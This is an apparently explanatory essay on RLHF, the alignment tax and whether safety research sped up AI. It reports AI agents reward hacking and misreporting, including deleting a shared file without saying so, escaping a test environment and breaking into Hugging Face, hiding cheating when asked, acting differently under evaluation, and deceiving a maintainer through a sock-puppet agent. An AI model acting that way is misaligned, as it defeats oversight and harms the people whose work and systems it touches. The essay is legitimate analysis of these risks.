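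This is roughly what Gray Swan, an AI security startup, set out to do in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from the company's own safety tests, including one that measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which researchers call reward hacking. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or exceeds a limit it should have respected. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

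Gray Swan tested 20 models. The table gives the share of runs in which eight of them cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
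| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. Training on human preferences (RLHF) has been standard in the industry for years, so the gap can't simply be due to some companies adopting it and others not. Company culture doesn't fully explain the gap either, since cheating rates among Google's own models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

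A supporter of the adoption argument could still point to the top of the table. OpenAI and Anthropic, which reported the original bonus, took the first seven places, and they also sell some of the most capable models in the world. An agent that deletes a colleague's files is a bad product, so companies have a commercial reason to prevent it. But this pattern is a correlation, like Leike's DALL·E 2 example. The differences also became visible only through an outside test, and models near the bottom were on sale too.

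Commercial pressure also helped create the problem. Developers now rely on reinforcement learning to make agents better at tasks such as programming, often with a computer checking the result, and an agent can learn to pass the check without doing the task. Companies adopted this training, like RLHF before it, because it pays. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker, mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehavior. It also reports that in July a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

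### How much a low cheating rate proves

Other tests from 2026 found more cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five leading models cheated when the UK's AI Security Institute tested them on cybersecurity tasks in July, and that most would not admit it when asked. The rate of cheating seems to depend heavily on the task and on what the agent believes it can get away with.

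Whether an agent cheats also depends on the agents around it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built from six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after they saw a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Businesses increasingly use agents in teams, so a low cheating rate for an agent tested alone may understate how often it will cheat in use.

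A low score doesn't establish good motives either. AI safety researcher Alex Meinke distinguishes reward hacking from reward seeking (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). A reward-seeking model works out what will score well and does that. Suppose such a model notices that it could rig the tests for a piece of software, but expects the grader to catch it, so it writes the software properly. Gray Swan would count that run as honest. The model might behave differently on a task where it expected nobody to check.

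Christiano said in his November lectures that AI systems can detect when someone is testing them and already adjust their behavior to what the evaluator seems to want. If so, even published safety scores encourage companies to produce models that do well on safety tests, which only partly overlaps with producing safe models. The tracker is still better than leaving customers to find out for themselves. Gray Swan also keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of training data.

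### When people can no longer judge the work

RLHF works because people can usually tell a better answer from a worse one. When a model is asked for a polite email, both the rater and the customer can see whether it has written one. But when a model designs a drug or writes a million lines of code, the raters may not be able to tell whether the work is good. If they can't, training rewards work that looks good to them, and customers, who generally know no more than the raters, will pay for work that looks good too.

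The technical method and the commercial incentive fail at about the same point. Until then, aligning a model better also makes it a better product. After that, the company would have to pay for more elaborate supervision, such as AI systems that help people check the work, and its customers might not notice any difference. The tax would become positive without anyone measuring the change, because researchers usually measure the bonus by what people prefer.

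Leike expected existing techniques to fail at this stage, but *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* also suggests why a positive tax might be bearable. If there is a solution to alignment that works for systems of any ability, people have to pay to find it only once. Even a tax of 10 or 100 times might then be acceptable, as long as they can raise more than the total cost in time. If every new generation of AI instead needs fresh alignment work, done by the generation before, the tax has to stay roughly level or it will compound. With a tax that doubled the cost at each step, the fifth generation would cost 32 times as much to align as it would have without any tax.

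On this view the bonus only has to last long enough to produce research, experienced staff and perhaps AI assistants that can do the harder work. Bai and colleagues had a similar plan in 2022. Their "initial goal" was a simple set of techniques for aligning models as capable as those of the time, which would serve as a baseline for better techniques. We can't infer from the success of RLHF whether companies would pay for those better techniques, because with RLHF they never had to choose between safety and profit.

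Christiano thinks the time for that choice has come. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series hosted by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his opening statement that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. Christiano put the chance at about 50% if development continues as fast as possible.

Part of Christiano's reasoning concerns RLHF, the kind of training he helped invent. According to *Sock puppets* (Field, 2026), he and Hinton called it a "temporary band-aid, not a cure". Training rewards a model for scoring well, which is different from teaching it to help people, and models are learning to game the scoring. Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation of Anthropic's Claude. To complete a challenge, the agent posted malicious code on GitHub. When a human maintainer stood in its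 way, it hid what it had done and created a second agent, which posed as a user of the software and vouched for the request. It also broke into the maintainer's email.

This is very different from the harmless hedging that InstructGPT learned from its raters, but the mechanism is similar. Both models learned what scores well. The later model had far more ways to get a high score, and some of them involved deceiving people.

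Christiano's warning is consistent with his 2023 defence of his work on RLHF. He made that defence on other grounds, and a method can be worth developing even if it won't be enough. He still sees some value in improving the current approach. In an interview the same month as the warning, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises his position as follows. Better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but after that, he thinks no single existing approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

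RLHF had been very successful at reducing the alignment tax, but in Toronto Christiano asked companies and governments to accept one. Gibbs reports that Christiano wants developers to slow down now, which he described as "not training GPT-7", until they have the means to stop safely later. The tax would be lost time, and a company that slowed down alone would risk losing customers to its rivals.

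## The case for fearing the bonus: safety research that sells speeds the field

If safety now depends on developers taking more time, research that brings powerful AI sooner leaves less time to make it safe. People who fear the alignment bonus think RLHF had this effect by making language models more useful, which attracted customers, investors and rivals. They expect the extra money and competition to bring dangerous systems sooner, and they don't think the safety gained makes up for the lost time.

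ChatGPT's release showed how a useful product can increase rivalry between AI companies. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a report that Google's parent company, Alphabet, declared a "code red" afterwards and put far more effort into AI products.

The argument holds whether RLHF added new ability or only made existing ability easier to use, since customers pay for either. The main disputes are about how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive as a result and how much RLHF improved safety.

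### Capabilities externalities

Economists call it an externality when a factory pollutes a river and harms people who never bought its goods. In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Thomas Woodside and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, applied the word to AI safety research. They used "capabilities externality" to mean the danger that a safety method, whatever its purpose, also speeds up the arrival of AGI.

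They were concerned with general capabilities, which help with almost any task, not specialised skills such as modelling the climate. Their list includes prediction, reasoning and planning. It also includes following clear instructions and being helpful, which RLHF improved most.

More capable systems often score better on safety measures too, so a better score can simply mean a more capable system. Hendrycks and Woodside therefore asked whether a method makes a system safer than one would expect at its level of ability. If f(c) is the usual safety of systems with general capability c, and s is the safety of a particular system, the quantity to improve is

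s − f(c)

Their example came from image recognition. Programs that are better at classifying ordinary photographs also tend to be better at detecting pictures unlike those they were trained on, which is a useful safety feature. A researcher could therefore report progress on safety just by building a better classifier. But if the trend continued to perfect classification, a program would still rate an unusual picture as stranger than an ordinary one only about 88% of the time (guessing gives 50%). Doing better takes methods aimed at safety itself.

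Hendrycks and Woodside thought that training on human preferences often fails this test. People prefer smarter models, so a reward model that learns what people like also learns what competent work looks like. They wanted researchers to teach models ethical values instead, such as keeping promises and caring about wellbeing, because these values teach a model much less about how to do tasks in general.

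Whether the 2022 models fail the test depends on how one measures capability. InstructGPT became far better at following instructions, while its toxicity fell only when the prompt asked for respect and its measured bias didn't fall. By that measure, it had a large capabilities externality for a small gain in safety. But its reading comprehension and translation got worse, so someone who measured capability by those skills might have passed the same model. Anthropic's harmlessness training, the part of RLHF that carried a tax, does better on the test than the part that produced the bonus, because it made models harder to misuse and slightly less helpful.

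Hendrycks and Woodside also considered whether a safety method that added no capability could still bring danger closer, because companies are more willing to release a system that seems safe. They judged this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly. They also argued that the same worry would count against any public discussion of AI risk, which may also attract investment to AI. So before ChatGPT, two of the people most concerned about capabilities externalities didn't think selling safer systems was the main danger.

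### What people said before ChatGPT

Much of the recorded alarm about RLHF dates from after 30 November 2022, when ChatGPT's release began to show how popular a trained chatbot might be. Earlier opinions were more varied, and many of the objections were unrelated to sales.

*InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a response written soon after OpenAI published its results, calls the work "fantastic". It recommends the work even to people who care only about capabilities, because a model with about 100 times fewer parameters had performed equally well. That overstates the result, since contractors preferred the small model but it did much worse on standard tests. Still, the work's appeal to people with no interest in safety was obvious early on, and the response presents that appeal as good news.

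That summer Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI risk for a large charitable funder, published an essay arguing that training a very powerful AI on human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover unless developers took specific countermeasures. A reader asked why people concerned about safety worked on RLHF, having heard critics say that it taught models brittle preferences, left room for deception and so moved the world towards more dangerous capabilities.

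One reply gave three reasons for working on human feedback. It was better than the alternative of training AI on fully automatic rewards, such as winning games, and hoping it would turn out helpful. It is the basis for more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge, as OpenAI's researchers had also pointed out. And researchers needed a realistic baseline to tell whether a new method was any better. The same person thought safety researchers should by then spend little additional time refining plain RLHF.

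Another participant suggested, without fully endorsing the idea, that safety researchers should leave RLHF to the companies, which had to work it out for their products anyway. The objection was that safety researchers were wasting effort they could spend on the problems RLHF would leave unsolved. Someone replied that it was heartening to think safety researchers had helped to "accelerate the adoption of this safer-looking paradigm".

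OpenAI's plan for alignment research, published in August 2022, set off a different argument. One critic wanted a technical reason to believe, before anyone trained InstructGPT, that the chance of disaster was below one in a billion. The demand is less odd than it sounds, because a one-in-a-billion chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive amounts to eight expected deaths. Another participant answered that avoiding risks that small didn't justify giving up promising research, at least for a model as weak as GPT-3. Both were discussing what the model itself might do, not how its success might affect the industry.

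The same month, in *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, OpenAI researcher Jacob Hilton listed InstructGPT among the company's recent alignment work. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed that classification. Another critic complained that RLHF selects for hiding problems, and that even without it the worst AI failures will look fine early on and go wrong later.

In the discussion of Hilton's post, a former OpenAI employee also wrote that the company as a whole had meaningfully hastened powerful AI without adequately considering the downsides, even though safety-minded colleagues had objected to several decisions. Many people at OpenAI had believed that hardware and other laboratories mostly determined the pace of progress. They also expected little useful alignment research to happen so far ahead of dangerous AI, which would make extra years less valuable.

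Another argument popular at OpenAI in its early days was that slow progress is also dangerous. If chips keep improving while AI research lags, a later breakthrough can be scaled up suddenly because so much computing power is already available. The former employee thought this effect was real and outweighed the value of the direct safety work that slower progress would have allowed. But they thought the other harms of speed were larger still, including less time for the community of safety researchers to grow.

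By the autumn of 2022, people had said that OpenAI was speeding up AI, that RLHF wouldn't be enough, and that learning preferences improves general capabilities. It is hard to find anyone in these discussions voicing the more specific fear that RLHF would speed up the field because it sells. That is only weak evidence that nobody held it, because people also talk in private, and one participant in the August discussion pointed out that some former OpenAI staff had signed agreements not to disparage the company.

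### Claims made after ChatGPT

Habryka says he did hold this view. In January 2023, replying to Christiano's defence of his own RLHF work, he wrote that he had spent two years telling people that RLHF was "pushing on commercialization bottlenecks". A commercialization bottleneck is whatever stops a company from turning an ability into a product. Habryka thought the biggest one for earlier chatbots was their tendency to say controversial things.

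He also recalled why people had disagreed with him. Christiano had argued that a lack of RLHF probably wasn't holding back sales, because if it were, researchers who cared about capabilities would already be working on RLHF, and they mostly weren't. This argument assumes that an industry quickly finds its best opportunities. ChatGPT's success suggests that AI companies had missed one, although people disagree about how much of that success came from RLHF.

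Habryka gave this account about two months after ChatGPT's release, when the prediction had begun to look right. He acknowledged that he might be misremembering his conversations with Christiano, and said that some of them were online and could be checked. His objection to calling InstructGPT alignment research fits the account, but he could have objected to the label without expecting the project to transform an industry. Until someone finds the earlier exchanges, his recollection of what he had said is weaker evidence than a dated warning from 2021 would be.

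The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) made a broader case that September in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*. He argues that practical alignment work is "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments. He writes that if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that internet users easily provoked into writing abuse in 2016, AI would still be getting minor mentions on page 19 of *The New York Times*.

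Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, complicates that prediction. It behaved badly in early 2023, and Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have used RLHF to make its faults less blatant. They add that the failure may have been good for the world, because it did little harm and made many more people aware of alignment problems. So a misbehaving chatbot can attract a lot of attention, though Nielsen may still be right that it wouldn't have attracted the same customers.

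Nielsen also compares alignment techniques to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb goes off. Nobody would build bombs that exploded at random, so the control mechanism is part of what makes a nuclear arsenal possible. This goes further than calling RLHF an imperfect safety method. Nielsen thinks even a perfectly obedient AI is dangerous, because it gives great power to whoever controls it, and others can copy the ideas while leaving out the restrictions. Guest and colleagues cite research that found anyone with a language model's weights could remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars.

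Better alignment techniques therefore can't answer Nielsen's objection by themselves. Someone who thinks the main danger is an AI that disobeys everyone has much more reason to want RLHF and its successors. Nielsen (2025) explicitly disagrees with that emphasis in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that people have focused too much on AI escaping control and too little on the power it will confer.

Yet Nielsen didn't conclude in 2023 that researchers should stop. He admired practical alignment work for testing ideas on real systems, where it is harder to fool oneself than in abstract argument. He also admired the honesty of Christiano's defence, but thought Christiano had only partly faced up to how much his work would hasten dangerous AI. Nielsen wrote that he was "genuinely torn" over an "alignment dilemma" in which the work may be the only way to learn how to build safe systems, but may also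 bring a bad outcome closer for little or no gain in safety.

### Should safety researchers avoid improving capabilities?

Hendrycks and Christiano had already argued about that dilemma in early 2023, in an online discussion of an interview with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had said that progress on capabilities had helped make AI systems safer, and that progress on safety had helped make them more capable. Christiano thought that this missed the main danger. In his view, the danger depends on how safe systems are when they reach a given level of ability, so reaching that level sooner doesn't help. But he also thought that safety researchers shouldn't avoid everything that improves capabilities, because they would give up realistic approaches to safety in return for small delays.

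Hendrycks replied that the delays weren't small. In his view, InstructGPT had made ChatGPT arrive far earlier, which made Google a stronger competitor and sent billions of dollars into AGI projects. He wanted researchers to aim for minimal capabilities externalities and measure them. When a safety method became a good way to raise general performance, he wanted them to turn to other work, since companies would then have every reason to develop that method themselves.

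Christiano proposed weighing the two effects against each other:

value = safety gained − X × acceleration

Here X is the number of units of safety needed to offset one unit of acceleration. He suggested comparing a project that yields 10 units of safety and 1 of capability with one that yields 1 unit of safety and no capability, where a unit of either takes about the same labour to discover. The first project is worth 10 − X and the second is worth 1, so the first is better whenever X is below 9. If X is 3, the first is worth 7. If X is 20, it is worth −10, which is a net harm, and the second project is clearly better.

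Hendrycks said that the underlying goal was to improve the ratio of safety to capabilities. The ratio that matters is the one for the whole field, and a project that adds some capability can raise it more than a project that adds none. Suppose the field has produced 20 units of safety and 100 of capability, a ratio of 0.20. Christiano's first project adds 10 units of safety and 1 of capability, which raises the ratio to 30/101, or about 0.30. His second adds 1 unit of safety and no capability, which raises it to 21/100, or 0.21. In a case like this, the first project serves both men's goals better.

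They disagreed mainly about what procedure researchers should follow. Hendrycks didn't trust researchers to estimate these quantities fairly when money, prestige and competition push towards more capable models. Suppose X is 5, and a project would actually give 2 units of safety and 1 of capability, making its value −3. A researcher who is fond of the project estimates 8 units of safety, calculates a value of +3 and goes ahead. A firm rule against capabilities externalities would prevent this mistake.

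The rule would also block Christiano's project with 10 units of safety, which is worth +5 when X is 5. If researchers stopped by the rule do the modest project instead, worth +1, then blocking the good project loses 4 units and blocking the bad one gains 4. With these numbers, the rule is worth having only if more than half of the projects it blocks are bad. Neither man estimated that share. Christiano complained that he hadn't seen a reasonable rough calculation from anyone who emphasised capabilities externalities. Their position looked to him like a moral rule applied where the usual reasons for moral rules didn't hold.

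The rule would also be hard to apply, because Hendrycks and Christiano couldn't agree on which research has externalities. Hendrycks thought work on honesty, interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and resistance to deliberately misleading inputs mostly had none. Christiano answered that unreliability and confident falsehoods were keeping AI out of many products, so any work that fixed them would be commercially valuable. Hendrycks replied that commercial value and general capability are different. He separated honesty, which means reporting what the model internally represents as true, from accuracy, which is plainly a capability.

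Hendrycks couldn't name an occasion when interpretability had improved the accuracy of a leading model. Guest and colleagues later found a possible case of it helping capabilities more broadly. Researchers who had extended the amount of text a model can handle said their work wouldn't have been possible without inspiration from interpretability. But Guest and colleagues doubt that such accidental insights matter much, given how many people are trying to improve capabilities on purpose.

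Hendrycks's distinction between value and capability does not fit well with his complaint about InstructGPT. The harm he described was commercial, since it came through ChatGPT's popularity and the money that followed. He can reply that his list of general capabilities includes helpfulness, so InstructGPT fails his test anyway. But then the list covers much of what makes any product useful, which was Christiano's objection to it.

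Christiano thought critics should object to how OpenAI released ChatGPT, which was free to everyone. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant earlier and used it for research without publicity, even though it believed demonstrations would help it raise money. The example shows that a company can do RLHF without starting a rush, but not that the rush was avoidable, because Anthropic's restraint didn't stop OpenAI and both companies had published descriptions of their methods.

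Christiano had more sympathy for a narrower rule, that safety researchers shouldn't build bigger models sooner just to study them. Work that needs a more capable model can usually wait until one exists, whereas a ban on all useful safety work would delay some of the most promising research indefinitely. His view also rested on his belief that others would have developed RLHF anyway, an argument that Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* calls dangerous.

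### The relative progress problem

By December 2023, the acceleration argument had reached advice for governments and charitable foundations that might fund alignment research. Guest and colleagues, who worked at policy research institutes, called it the "relative progress problem" when alignment work advances dangerous capabilities more than it advances safeguards, which include laws and better computer security as well as technical methods.

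People who fear a negative alignment tax cite RLHF as an example of how profit speeds up the field, since it made GPT-4 more useful and so probably more profitable. More useful models can also speed up AI research directly, because developers use them to write code and prepare data.

Funding for safety can also end up paying for capabilities work. Both kinds of research need the same chips and skills, and an applicant can often describe a project as either. Even warnings about AI can backfire, because an argument that AI could be catastrophic usually implies that it could be very powerful. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were all founded partly out of concern about the risks.

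Guest and colleagues recommend that public funders focus on work that reduces large risks without making products much more useful. Companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness, so public money spent on it may only replace private money. They suggest, for example, creating small, contained examples of dangerous misbehavior, such as a model that deceives its trainers, so that researchers can study how it arises.

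Guest and colleagues also suggest sharing some findings only with people building safeguards, if the same findings would help others build more dangerous systems. This conflicts with Bai and colleagues' hope in 2022 that companies would share alignment data so that good methods could spread. Guest and colleagues recognise that secrecy makes research harder to check and build on, and think it will often be the wrong choice.

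### The dangerous valley

A safety method can also make a catastrophe more likely without improving anyone's next model. A developer won't release a system that is obviously unsafe. But if the method makes the system somewhat safer, the developer may decide that the remaining risk is worth taking, even though the rest of society would suffer most of the harm from a catastrophe. Guest and colleagues call this the "dangerous valley problem".

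Suppose a developer would earn $1 billion by releasing a system but lose everything it owns, worth $10 billion, in a catastrophe. Society, including the developer, would gain $5 billion from the release but lose $1 trillion in a catastrophe. The table shows the expected gain or loss to each from a release at three levels of risk.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected result | Society's expected result |
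|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$2 billion | −$295 billion |
| 5% | +$0.5 billion | −$45 billion |
| 0.1% | +$0.99 billion | +$4 billion |

At 30%, the developer keeps the system to itself and nobody is harmed. Alignment work that cuts the risk to 5% makes the system six times safer, but it also persuades the developer to release it, so society is $45 billion worse off on average than if nobody had done the work. Only when the risk falls below 0.5% does society gain from the release. In general, if B is the benefit of a release and L the loss in a catastrophe, the valley covers every probability p for which

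B_society / L_society < p < B_developer / L_developer

The valley exists because the developer receives a fifth of the benefit but bears only a hundredth of the loss. A developer that bore the whole loss would have no incentive to enter it. The calculation assumes the developer knows the risk. A developer that underestimates it could enter the valley by mistake, which is more likely if alignment training has removed the obvious signs of trouble.

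GPT-4 shows how safety training can turn a model that no company would sell into a product. OpenAI first used RLHF to make it as helpful as possible. Guest and colleagues quote an outside tester who posed as a radical opposed to AI and asked that version how to slow progress. It suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some. OpenAI trained the model to be less harmful before releasing it, and nobody suggests that the company had planned to sell the earlier version.

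None of this shows that GPT-4 was in the valley, since its remaining danger may have been small compared with its benefits, and the models of 2022 were weaker still. The problem becomes serious when a model could do enormous damage and its safety training works most of the time. It can also arise before release, because a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous during training. A partly effective safety method could then lead a company to begin a training run it would otherwise have thought too risky.

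Guest and colleagues expect alignment to be highly beneficial if governments and companies deal with these problems, and they don't conclude that funders should give up on it. More alignment work can move a system out of the valley to the safe side. Until it does, they want regulators to be able to refuse a licence to train or release a risky model, and developers to guard their models' weights well enough that a more reckless group can't steal and release them.

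## How much the field was sped up: the competing estimates

Nobody has measured how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of RLHF. The most detailed estimates come from an online argument that began on 25 January 2023, when Paul Christiano published a defence of his work on RLHF and Oliver Habryka disputed it. Christiano later guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had brought it forward by 8 to 16 weeks.

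These guesses are closer than they look, because one is for a single researcher's work and the other is for a product that many people built. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release by itself sped up the field by 1 to 4 weeks. The two men also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF, and there is some evidence on that.

### Why Christiano worked on RLHF

Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people judge its actions by their likely consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might behave well until it could do something irreversible.

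He was more interested in solving those problems than in RLHF itself. But most of the machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had no reason to care what would go wrong once it worked. The more ambitious methods also needed the same machinery, so he built the basic version first.

Applying reinforcement learning from human feedback to language took longer than Christiano had hoped. In 2017 he tried it on an older kind of language model, but the results weren't good enough to continue. Geoffrey Irving, who eventually wanted to have AI systems debate each other, started a larger team at OpenAI in 2018, and it finished its first language project in 2019. Christiano took over when Irving left for DeepMind, then left OpenAI at the start of 2021, a year before the company announced InstructGPT.

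Christiano still thinks the work was worthwhile, mainly because advanced failures are hard to study before anyone has fixed the ordinary ones. But he concedes most of the follow-up methods didn't work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only later. He had expected them to work on models about a hundredth of the size they needed. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on something else.

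### Why he expected little acceleration

In January 2023 Christiano thought RLHF was not very important to AI companies' profits. He wrote that training by imitation worked nearly as well and that cruder fixes could deal with many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more as models improved, but he thought this would also make it more certain that somebody would develop it.

In his argument with Dan Hendrycks in early 2023, he also used head counts to estimate that if 10% of AI researchers worked on safety and completely ignored capabilities externalities, they would speed up progress by less than 1%. He thought even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed it up by only about 3%, because researchers get in each other's way and computing power matters too. The 3% figure roughly fits progress growing with the cube root of the number of researchers, since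 the cube root of 1.1 is about 1.03.

An average like this is a poor guide to one unusual project, and Christiano agreed that one should look at the details of each case. Another participant answered that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people worried about safety, and cited Christiano's work on human feedback as a prime example. Christiano replied that such ideas mostly don't affect progress. He thought the field persistently overrates clever ideas and underrates spending more money on bigger models. In his view, if safety-minded people sped anything up, they did it mainly by training GPT-3, and they did that deliberately.

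This makes RLHF a minor part of the history of AI, but it is in tension with the claim that others would soon have developed it. Christiano describes RLHF as a typical case of the unclever approach, in which you "just stack layers and optimize the thing you care about". If researchers tend to neglect that approach, they might have neglected RLHF for some time too.

Long after publishing his defence, Christiano added a footnote with what he called wild guesses about his own contribution. He put himself among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, though not in the top ten. He guessed that between 2017 and 2020 his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and shortened the time to powerful AI by perhaps a few days. Both guesses about speed are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They exclude what Irving's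 team and the later InstructGPT team did without him, so they are not an estimate for RLHF as a whole.

### Whether a delay would have lasted

Christiano also doubted that holding RLHF back would have gained much time. He thought people would have gone on underestimating AI and companies would have spent less on it, but the underlying models would still have improved. People would have discovered their mistake later and more suddenly, and spending would then have risen faster from a lower starting point.

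A sudden rise in spending on training runs could be more dangerous than steady growth. If the largest run costs $1 billion when AI becomes able to transform the world, a company with $10 billion to spend can immediately make one ten times larger. If the largest run already costs $10 billion, a tenfold jump is much harder to pay for. Christiano thought the $10 billion case was significantly better, and he expected effects of this kind to cancel most of the benefit of a delay.

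His argument also depends on when people do the most useful safety research. He expects them to do nearly all of it once they have systems close to dangerous, which would make a week in 2018 worth little. But which week a speed-up removes isn't obvious. Suppose 100 people work on safety in 2018 and 5,000 in the last year before AI becomes dangerous. If the number grows because AI is advancing, skipping a week of progress in 2018 loses 100 person-weeks of research. If it grows independently of AI progress, because researchers take years to train, the danger arrives a week earlier and the loss is 5,000 person-weeks.

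Christiano's argument depends on safety research growing as AI progresses. The former OpenAI employee who wanted more time for the safety research community to grow assumed a more fixed pace of growth. Both assumptions are probably partly true, so a speedup of the same few days could do almost no harm or a fair amount.

### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano found this unreasonable because, if every comparable event were credited with an effect that large, the total would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. His examples of such events included Microsoft's willingness to invest in OpenAI and Google's early decision not to build bigger language models aggressively.

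Habryka's answer went as follows:

1. Total AI investment in 2023 was about $200 billion to $500 billion, including what companies such as Google and Microsoft spent internally.
2. About half of that varies from year to year, which is $100 billion to $250 billion.
3. About half of the variation depends on which products succeed, which is $50 billion to $125 billion.
4. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8 to 20% of this, which seemed about right for by far the biggest AI product in years.

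Christiano then corrected part of his own objection. When causes are independent, their squares add up, rather than the effects themselves:

σ² = e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …

Here σ is the standard deviation of investment (roughly, how far it typically differs from the average) and each e is the effect of one cause. If σ is $100 billion, it allows for 100 separate causes worth $10 billion each, because 100 × 10² = 100². So $10 billion was not absurdly large, though it could still have been wrong.

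Another participant thought the total was too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and spent twice as much on equipment as on salaries averaging $300,000, each would be paying about 55,000 people out of a workforce of only about 100,000 to 200,000. The participant would have guessed about $50 billion for the major companies combined. A smaller total makes $10 billion a larger share, but also harder to believe, since Habryka had defended the figure as a reasonable fraction of the total.

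Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment than Habryka. Once he saw how much Habryka was including, he was probably willing to accept an increase of 2 to 5% ($10 billion out of $200–500 billion). He guessed that this could bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year.

Habryka thought these dollars were worse than average, because much of the money would go to companies aiming directly at AGI. He guessed that each did 3 to 5 times as much harm. Neither man multiplied the figures together, but if the effect is proportional, the result is

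(1 to 2 weeks) × (3 to 5) = 3 to 10 weeks

If the increase lasted only a year, the speedup would be less than 5 weeks. Habryka's estimate of 8 to 16 weeks is higher partly because he allowed for a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse.

| Who | What the guess covers | How much sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment for one year | Under 1 week |
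| Christiano | 2–5% more AI investment in general | 1–2 weeks |
| Christiano | OpenAI's decision to release ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The investment and rivalry that ChatGPT caused | 8–16 weeks |

None of these estimates is for RLHF itself. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make its share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano gave no percentage, but he thought a version of ChatGPT without RLHF would have had a very similar effect. If RLHF accounted for 10% of his 1 to 4 weeks, its share would be between one and three days. Their disagreement over RLHF's role would therefore make the gap between their estimates several times wider.

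Christiano also thought that ChatGPT mostly closed a gap between what language models could do and what people believed they could do, and that the release of GPT-4 would probably have closed it anyway. GPT-4 came out about three and a half months after ChatGPT. If ChatGPT raised investment by $10 billion a year, and GPT-4 would have had the same effect from March 2023, then ChatGPT added only about $3 billion in total. This is a good reason to lower the estimate for ChatGPT's release, but a weaker reason to lower the estimate for RLHF, because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 with RLHF too.

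Habryka raised his estimate of the impact by 50% after the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Applied to the original figure, that makes $15 billion, or 3 to 7.5% of his range for total investment. He worried more about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks of acceleration. With both Microsoft and Google fully committed to AI, he expected governments to find it much harder to regulate. Someone replied that very large companies often like regulation because they can afford to comply and smaller rivals can't.

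### What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

ChatGPT differed from GPT-3 in more than RLHF, contrary to Habryka's claim that RLHF was "approximately the only difference" between them. OpenAI (2022) built ChatGPT on a newer model from its GPT-3.5 series, which had finished training early that year. Before applying RLHF, OpenAI trained the model to imitate conversations in which its trainers had played both the user and the assistant, mixed with InstructGPT data converted into dialogue. It also let the public use ChatGPT for free.

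The table compares ChatGPT with other systems that come up in the argument.

| System | Base model | Training after prediction | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of demonstrations and top-rated answers | OpenAI's API customers |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | RLHF | OpenAI's API customers |
| ChatGPT | GPT-3.5 | Imitation of conversations, then RLHF | Anyone, for free |
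| Bing's "Sydney" | Stronger than GPT-3.5 | Disputed | Bing users, with live web search |
| Anthropic's assistant | Anthropic's own | RLHF | Anthropic's researchers and testers in 2022 |

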